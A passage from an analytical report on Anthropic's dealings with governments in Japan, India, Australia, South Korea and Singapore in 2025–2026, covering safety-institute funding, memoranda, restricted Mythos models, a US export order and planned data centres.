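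Anthropic had added to the sense of urgency through its reports of misuse, not through anything known from Amodei's visit. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for cyber espionage, with people doing only 10 to 20% of the work. The Cabinet Office summarised the case in its slides on strengthening J-AISI, right after the page on the memorandum.

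The government put 8.8 billion yen into J-AISI's expansion through the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, about 23 times the amount in the previous one. Japan's Cabinet Office planned to spend it on:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output in Japanese, which J-AISI would offer to companies;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents;
- research on robots that work alongside people, carried out by a national research institute;
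- a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

Much of this goes beyond testing frontier models, and the item closest to such testing funds a study first. The money is a large increase, but it did not immediately enable J-AISI to test a new Claude model.

The staffing plan is also more cautious than Takaichi's order. Under the April roadmap, J-AISI would grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200. Thirteen of the new staff would be officials on loan from elsewhere in government for one or two years. Three would work on AI security and national security, and five on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as healthcare and finance. J-AISI was recruiting researchers and engineers separately, but according to its annual report, a shortage of AI specialists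 and limits on public-sector pay made this difficult.

J-AISI still had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. In May, Murakami (村上, 2026) confirmed in *AISIの活動紹介* that it planned to expand to 60, and said it was working towards being able to evaluate AI itself, as Britain's institute did. To show why such tests were necessary, she used the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had just withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. By July, J-AISI's organisation chart included groups for evaluation research and safety verification. No later staff count is readily available, and the institute has until the end of March 2027 to reach 60.

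There is little sign of joint work with Anthropic. J-AISI's annual report, published five months after the signing, records the memorandum but no activity under it. No joint evaluation, tool or benchmark was publicly known by early December 2026. The two sides may have exchanged methods and views in private, which would fulfil much of what the summaries describe.

Anthropic also lost its special position when J-AISI signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes the memorandum as a way to explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity does not appear in the summaries of the Anthropic agreement. In June the government drafted a revision of the AI Basic Plan that called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, with Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's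 *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Britain already had the early access to the latest models that the LDP subcommittee wanted for J-AISI. Its AI minister confirmed in October that the country would keep this access for safety testing, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

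## 2026: more offices, more agreements and restricted models

Amodei returned to Bengaluru on 16 February 2026 to open the office Anthropic had announced four months earlier. It was the company's second in Asia, after Tokyo. Anthropic opened offices in Sydney, Seoul and Singapore by October, and the governments of all three countries signed memoranda with the company.

### Amodei in India, February 2026

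At the opening, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue in India had doubled since October. Reuters' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei said the same that day. ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Hails India's "Technical Intensity" Driving Claude's Growth* (2026) quotes him telling about 250 developers that growth was "even more extreme in India" than elsewhere.

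That comparison is doubtful. In September 2025 Anthropic reported worldwide run-rate revenue of just over $5 billion. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, later said revenue was $9 billion at the end of that year, according to *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026). If he also meant run-rate revenue, the whole company nearly doubled its revenue in about four months, and India may only have kept pace. India's share of Claude use seems to have fallen, from 7.2% in September to the 5.8% that Business Today (2026) gives for February.

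The opening also brought some evidence of use beyond programmers, which had been scarce in October, though the projects were small for a country of India's size. The education charity Pratham was testing a Claude-based exam practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools, and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of the year. Adalat AI, a legal non-profit, launched a national WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to update people on their court cases. India has 50 million cases pending. The statistics ministry had built a server through which AI systems can query official data, using a connection standard that Anthropic created. Amodei said government bodies elsewhere generally "don't move this fast".

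He was also much more open about risk than he was in October. The Times of India's *India must use AI to make governance efficient, citizen-centric* paraphrased him as saying at the Bengaluru event that AI would bring great value and also big economic turmoil. The newspaper blamed a worldwide plunge in software and IT services shares on Anthropic's recent tools for legal, sales and marketing work.

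Three days later Amodei spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) contains the full five-minute address. He named three concerns: AI models acting on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. His wording on displacement was milder than the newspaper's. He said only that rapid change "may lead to a time of disruption" and did not repeat his forecast about entry-level jobs.

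In the speech, Amodei offered to work with the Indian government on testing models for safety and security risks, as Anthropic already did with institutes elsewhere. He also promised to share more of the company's data on AI and jobs with the government, and to bring together economists, labour leaders and policymakers. He had made neither offer publicly in October.

In a separate conversation at the summit, Amodei thought AI might lift growth in rich countries to 10% a year and wondered whether India could reach 20 or 25%, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026). He admitted that this "sounds absurd" and that no country had ever done it. At 25% a year, an economy doubles in just over three years. He argued that India had technical skill, an eagerness to adopt AI and a lot of catching up to do, and that AI could combine these. In the reported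 remarks, he didn't explain how AI would speed up the building of power stations, roads and factories, which catch-up growth also needs. He also said that displacement was a particular concern for India.

At the summit, Modi asked the technology leaders on stage to join hands, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not hold each other's. When the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Amodei why in an interview released on 17 June, he said that the summit was "extremely disorganised" and that someone had, at the last minute, changed the order in which they stood. The Wire's *Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands* (2026) has a transcript.

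Leaders of Congress, the main opposition party, circulated the clip, and one of them, Abhishek Singhvi, said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya of the ruling BJP replied that Congress had edited out a clarification, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India’s AI Summit ‘disorganized’* (Sunil, 2026) also reports. Malviya had a point, because Amodei had said he meant nothing bad "about India in particular" and that all summits with heads of state were like this. But Amodei did not take back the criticism, and *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) had already described long lines and mishaps in February.

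### What Australia wanted from Amodei

The public accounts of Amodei's meetings with Modi and Takaichi are short and polite. Australian officials' briefing papers, released under freedom of information law, are far more direct.

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, met Amodei in a New Delhi hotel on 18 February, the day before the summit speech. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026), the brief for that meeting, listed what the government wanted:

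- major investments that benefited Australia and added to its electricity supply;
- the same promises Anthropic had made in the United States about grid costs, new power generation and local communities;
- an explanation of the company's problems with Australian copyright law;
- a commitment to work with Australia on the safety and security of frontier AI.

Amodei travelled to Canberra six weeks later and signed a memorandum at a meeting with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 1 April. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for the meeting, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), again put investment first. It advised ministers to tell him that Australia offered stability, renewable energy, land and talent. It also summarised his forecast about entry-level jobs and asked ministers to stress the importance of managing AI's effect on the economy and society.

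Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States, but had told officials that Australia was "high on its list" of places to build others. According to the brief, it was looking for democratic countries that shared its values. That fits Amodei's earlier opposition to data centres in places with "divided loyalties". Officials blacked out the sentence about the list in the industry department's released copy, but it is legible in the copy from the prime minister's department.

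The government got part of what it wanted. By April Anthropic had promised to pay its share of transmission and generation costs in Australia, as it had in America. It also agreed in the memorandum to follow the government's new expectations for data centre developers. Emails released with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) show that a senior official had asked in March to discuss how the memorandum could recognise these expectations. Anthropic had some influence over them, since further papers from the department (2026) record that officials consulted the company while drafting them. The memorandum does not mention copyright or specify an amount of investment.

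Anthropic's description of the safety work goes further than the memorandum. Anthropic (2026) said it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It compared this to its arrangements with the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) promises "technical exchanges and collaborations" and mentions neither joint evaluations nor early access. There is also no public evidence that Japan's institute had early access by then. The two sides could still agree on more, because officials saw the memorandum as a framework for detailed agreements. Officials had also drawn up an agenda for technical talks on red teaming, monitoring after release and how to report a crisis that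 threatened the public.

The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Wong and Shteyman in *Better world* that Australia should put real funding into AI instead of relying on a non-binding document. He also said that making Anthropic's models safe was not enough if Google's and OpenAI's were not. The government had said it was open to similar arrangements with other companies, which partly answers his second point.

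Ministers presented the agreement mainly as an economic success. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of "securing investment into Australia's energy grid" in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026), though Anthropic had only said it was exploring such investments. The only sum Anthropic announced was AUD$3 million in Claude credits for four research institutions working mostly on disease. Amodei, for his part, talked in Canberra about surveillance and military competition with autocracies. The Sydney office opened at the end of April (Anthropic, 2026).

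### Seoul and Singapore

Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June and signed a memorandum with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT the same week. The internet company Naver had already given Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation, and Samsung's IT services arm was deploying Claude to employees of Samsung Electronics. Anthropic also promised access for up to 60 researchers at a group of Korean universities, partly for work on AI safety.

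An office in Singapore followed in October. Singapore ranked second of 121 countries, behind Australia, for Claude use relative to population, according to company data (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*). More than 1,500 engineers at the government's technology agency were using Claude Code. Ben Mann, the co-founder who had appeared with Amodei in Tokyo, signed a memorandum with the digital ministry.

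The table compares the three agreements. The Australian column is based on the agreement's full text, the Korean column on the summary in Anthropic (2026), and the Singaporean column on Constantin's (2026) account in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*.

| Subject | Australia (April) | South Korea (June) | Singapore (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute | Evaluating model safety in Korean with the Korea AI Safety Institute; exchanging information on AI-enabled cyber threats | Technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response |
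| Public-sector use | Explore uses in the public service | Support safe adoption across the public sector | Responsible adoption in the public and private sectors |
| Skills | Support for training, including in small businesses | Not in the summary | Skills work offered by Anthropic |
| Investment | Operations to follow data centre expectations; no sum | Not in the summary | No sum |

The Korean agreement is the most specific about testing, because it names a task and the body that will carry it out. The task is useful because safeguards can work less well in one language than in another. Singapore plans exchanges on incident response, a subject that the summaries of the Japanese agreement leave out.

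It is unclear how much the public will learn from this testing. Constantin cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. She also notes that in May OpenAI committed S$300 million (about $235 million) and roughly 200 jobs to an AI lab in Singapore, whereas Anthropic gave no sum or headcount.

### Restricted models and the June export order

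Anthropic's strongest models strained these relationships more than the terms of any memorandum did. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally because it was so good at finding software flaws. A bank can use such a model to find and repair its own weaknesses, but an attacker could use it to find them first. Anthropic therefore limited access at first to about 50 organisations, including large American technology companies.

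This left most foreign governments and banks without the best tool against a new danger. Japan sought access and set up a working group with its three largest banks. On 15 May Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, in Tokyo. According to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*, Taira said afterwards that Sellitto hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks and had called Japan one of Anthropic's most important countries. Taira's account includes no promise of access by any date.

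On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to its Mythos access programme. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them. She said Japan was "very grateful", as Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports. South Korea joined the programme at about the same time.

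One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards, went on sale to the public. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to switch them off within 90 minutes. The company tried to negotiate, but a few hours later the Commerce Department sent an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models. *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (新田 and 田邉, 2026), an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, gives this timeline.

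The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which would include most people hired in Tokyo or Bengaluru. The company said it had no technical way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone for almost three weeks.

Asian customers therefore lost the new models at the same time as American customers, but for a different reason, since the order was aimed at foreigners. Companies that had bought Fable 5 learned that a product could disappear three days after its release. Japan's government and banks had been in the programme for only ten days. 新田 and 田邉 wrote that large Japanese banks had been testing Mythos Preview and now had to rethink procedures they were still introducing. They thought the order was most likely a one-off measure, but advised Japanese companies to prepare for being cut off for political reasons by using several suppliers and practising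 switching between them.

They also call this the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model itself. Amodei had long campaigned for export controls on chips for China. This order applied export controls to his own company's product and affected allies as well as rivals.

Judging by their actions, the South Korean and Japanese governments did not turn away from Anthropic after the order. South Korea's science ministry signed its memorandum within a week of the order, while the models were still off. At the Seoul opening, reporters asked about Korea's lost access, and Anthropic's executives refused to comment. Nam adds that the Washington Post later linked the order to concerns about a Korean telecom operator's alleged ties to China. Japan's government was drafting plans for closer cooperation with AI developers that same month.

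Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the order was a reason to invest more in his country's AI industry. 新田 and 田邉 made a similar case to their government. Japan's AI plan concentrated on robots and industrial data, and they thought the government should reconsider how to develop or secure frontier models. This would be expensive, and a Japanese model might still lag behind the American ones, but the US government could not cut off access to it.

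The episode also showed how little Anthropic could guarantee. Sellitto may have been sincere in his promise to Japan, but the decision belonged to the US government. The Australian memorandum, signed in April, contains nothing about continued access, and neither do the summaries of the later agreements in Seoul and Singapore.

### Computing in Japan and a lab in India

Anthropic was in the final stage of talks with the IT company NTT Data about its first data centre in Japan, according to a Nikkei Asia report that IT之家 relayed on 13 October in *消息称Anthropic即将谈妥其首座日本数据中心* (2026). The 500-megawatt site would be in Osaka and cost more than 1 trillion yen to build, excluding chips. The two companies expected to sign by the end of March 2027, and part of the centre could open in 2028 at the earliest. It would first run on power generated on site, for example by fuel cells, because a grid connection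 takes longer.

Anthropic was considering more than one site. The Tokyo-based manager it was recruiting that month would help bring "multiple gigawatts" of capacity into operation, according to EconoTimes. The manager would coordinate sites, energy, finance and dealings with government, but department heads in San Francisco would hire and manage the specialists.

By late November, Anthropic was discussing a second site with JERA, Japan's largest power generator, which was also talking to four other American companies about data centres beside its power stations near Tokyo. The first of these data centres, in Chiba, could reach 400 megawatts and cost more than $15 billion, according to *Japan's JERA in Talks With Anthropic and Meta* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Nikkei report. The talks were at an early stage, and JERA might choose another customer. Even if Anthropic took all the capacity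 at both sites, it would have only 900 megawatts.

Computing on this scale would be a much larger investment than any Anthropic announced in Japan in 2025. But it would not protect Japanese users from another order like the one in June, which applied to people by nationality, regardless of where the servers were.

India's new commitment is much smaller. On 3 December Anthropic announced an "applied frontier AI lab" that should start work in early 2027, according to IANS's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). A small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, research institutions and non-profits on a few projects. These could include access to public services, cyber defence, and tools for health workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages. "We're starting small," said Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs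 officer, who announced the lab during a three-day visit in which he also met the top official at India's IT ministry.

The lab's engineers will be based in Bengaluru and Delhi and will use existing Claude models, not develop new ones as the lab's name might suggest, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室* (2026). The lab builds on work already under way with two government bodies. PTI's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) describes projects with the national e-governance division to modernise public services, and with CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, to defend against attacks. These projects use Claude for the Indian state, whereas Amodei had proposed in February to test Claude for safety.
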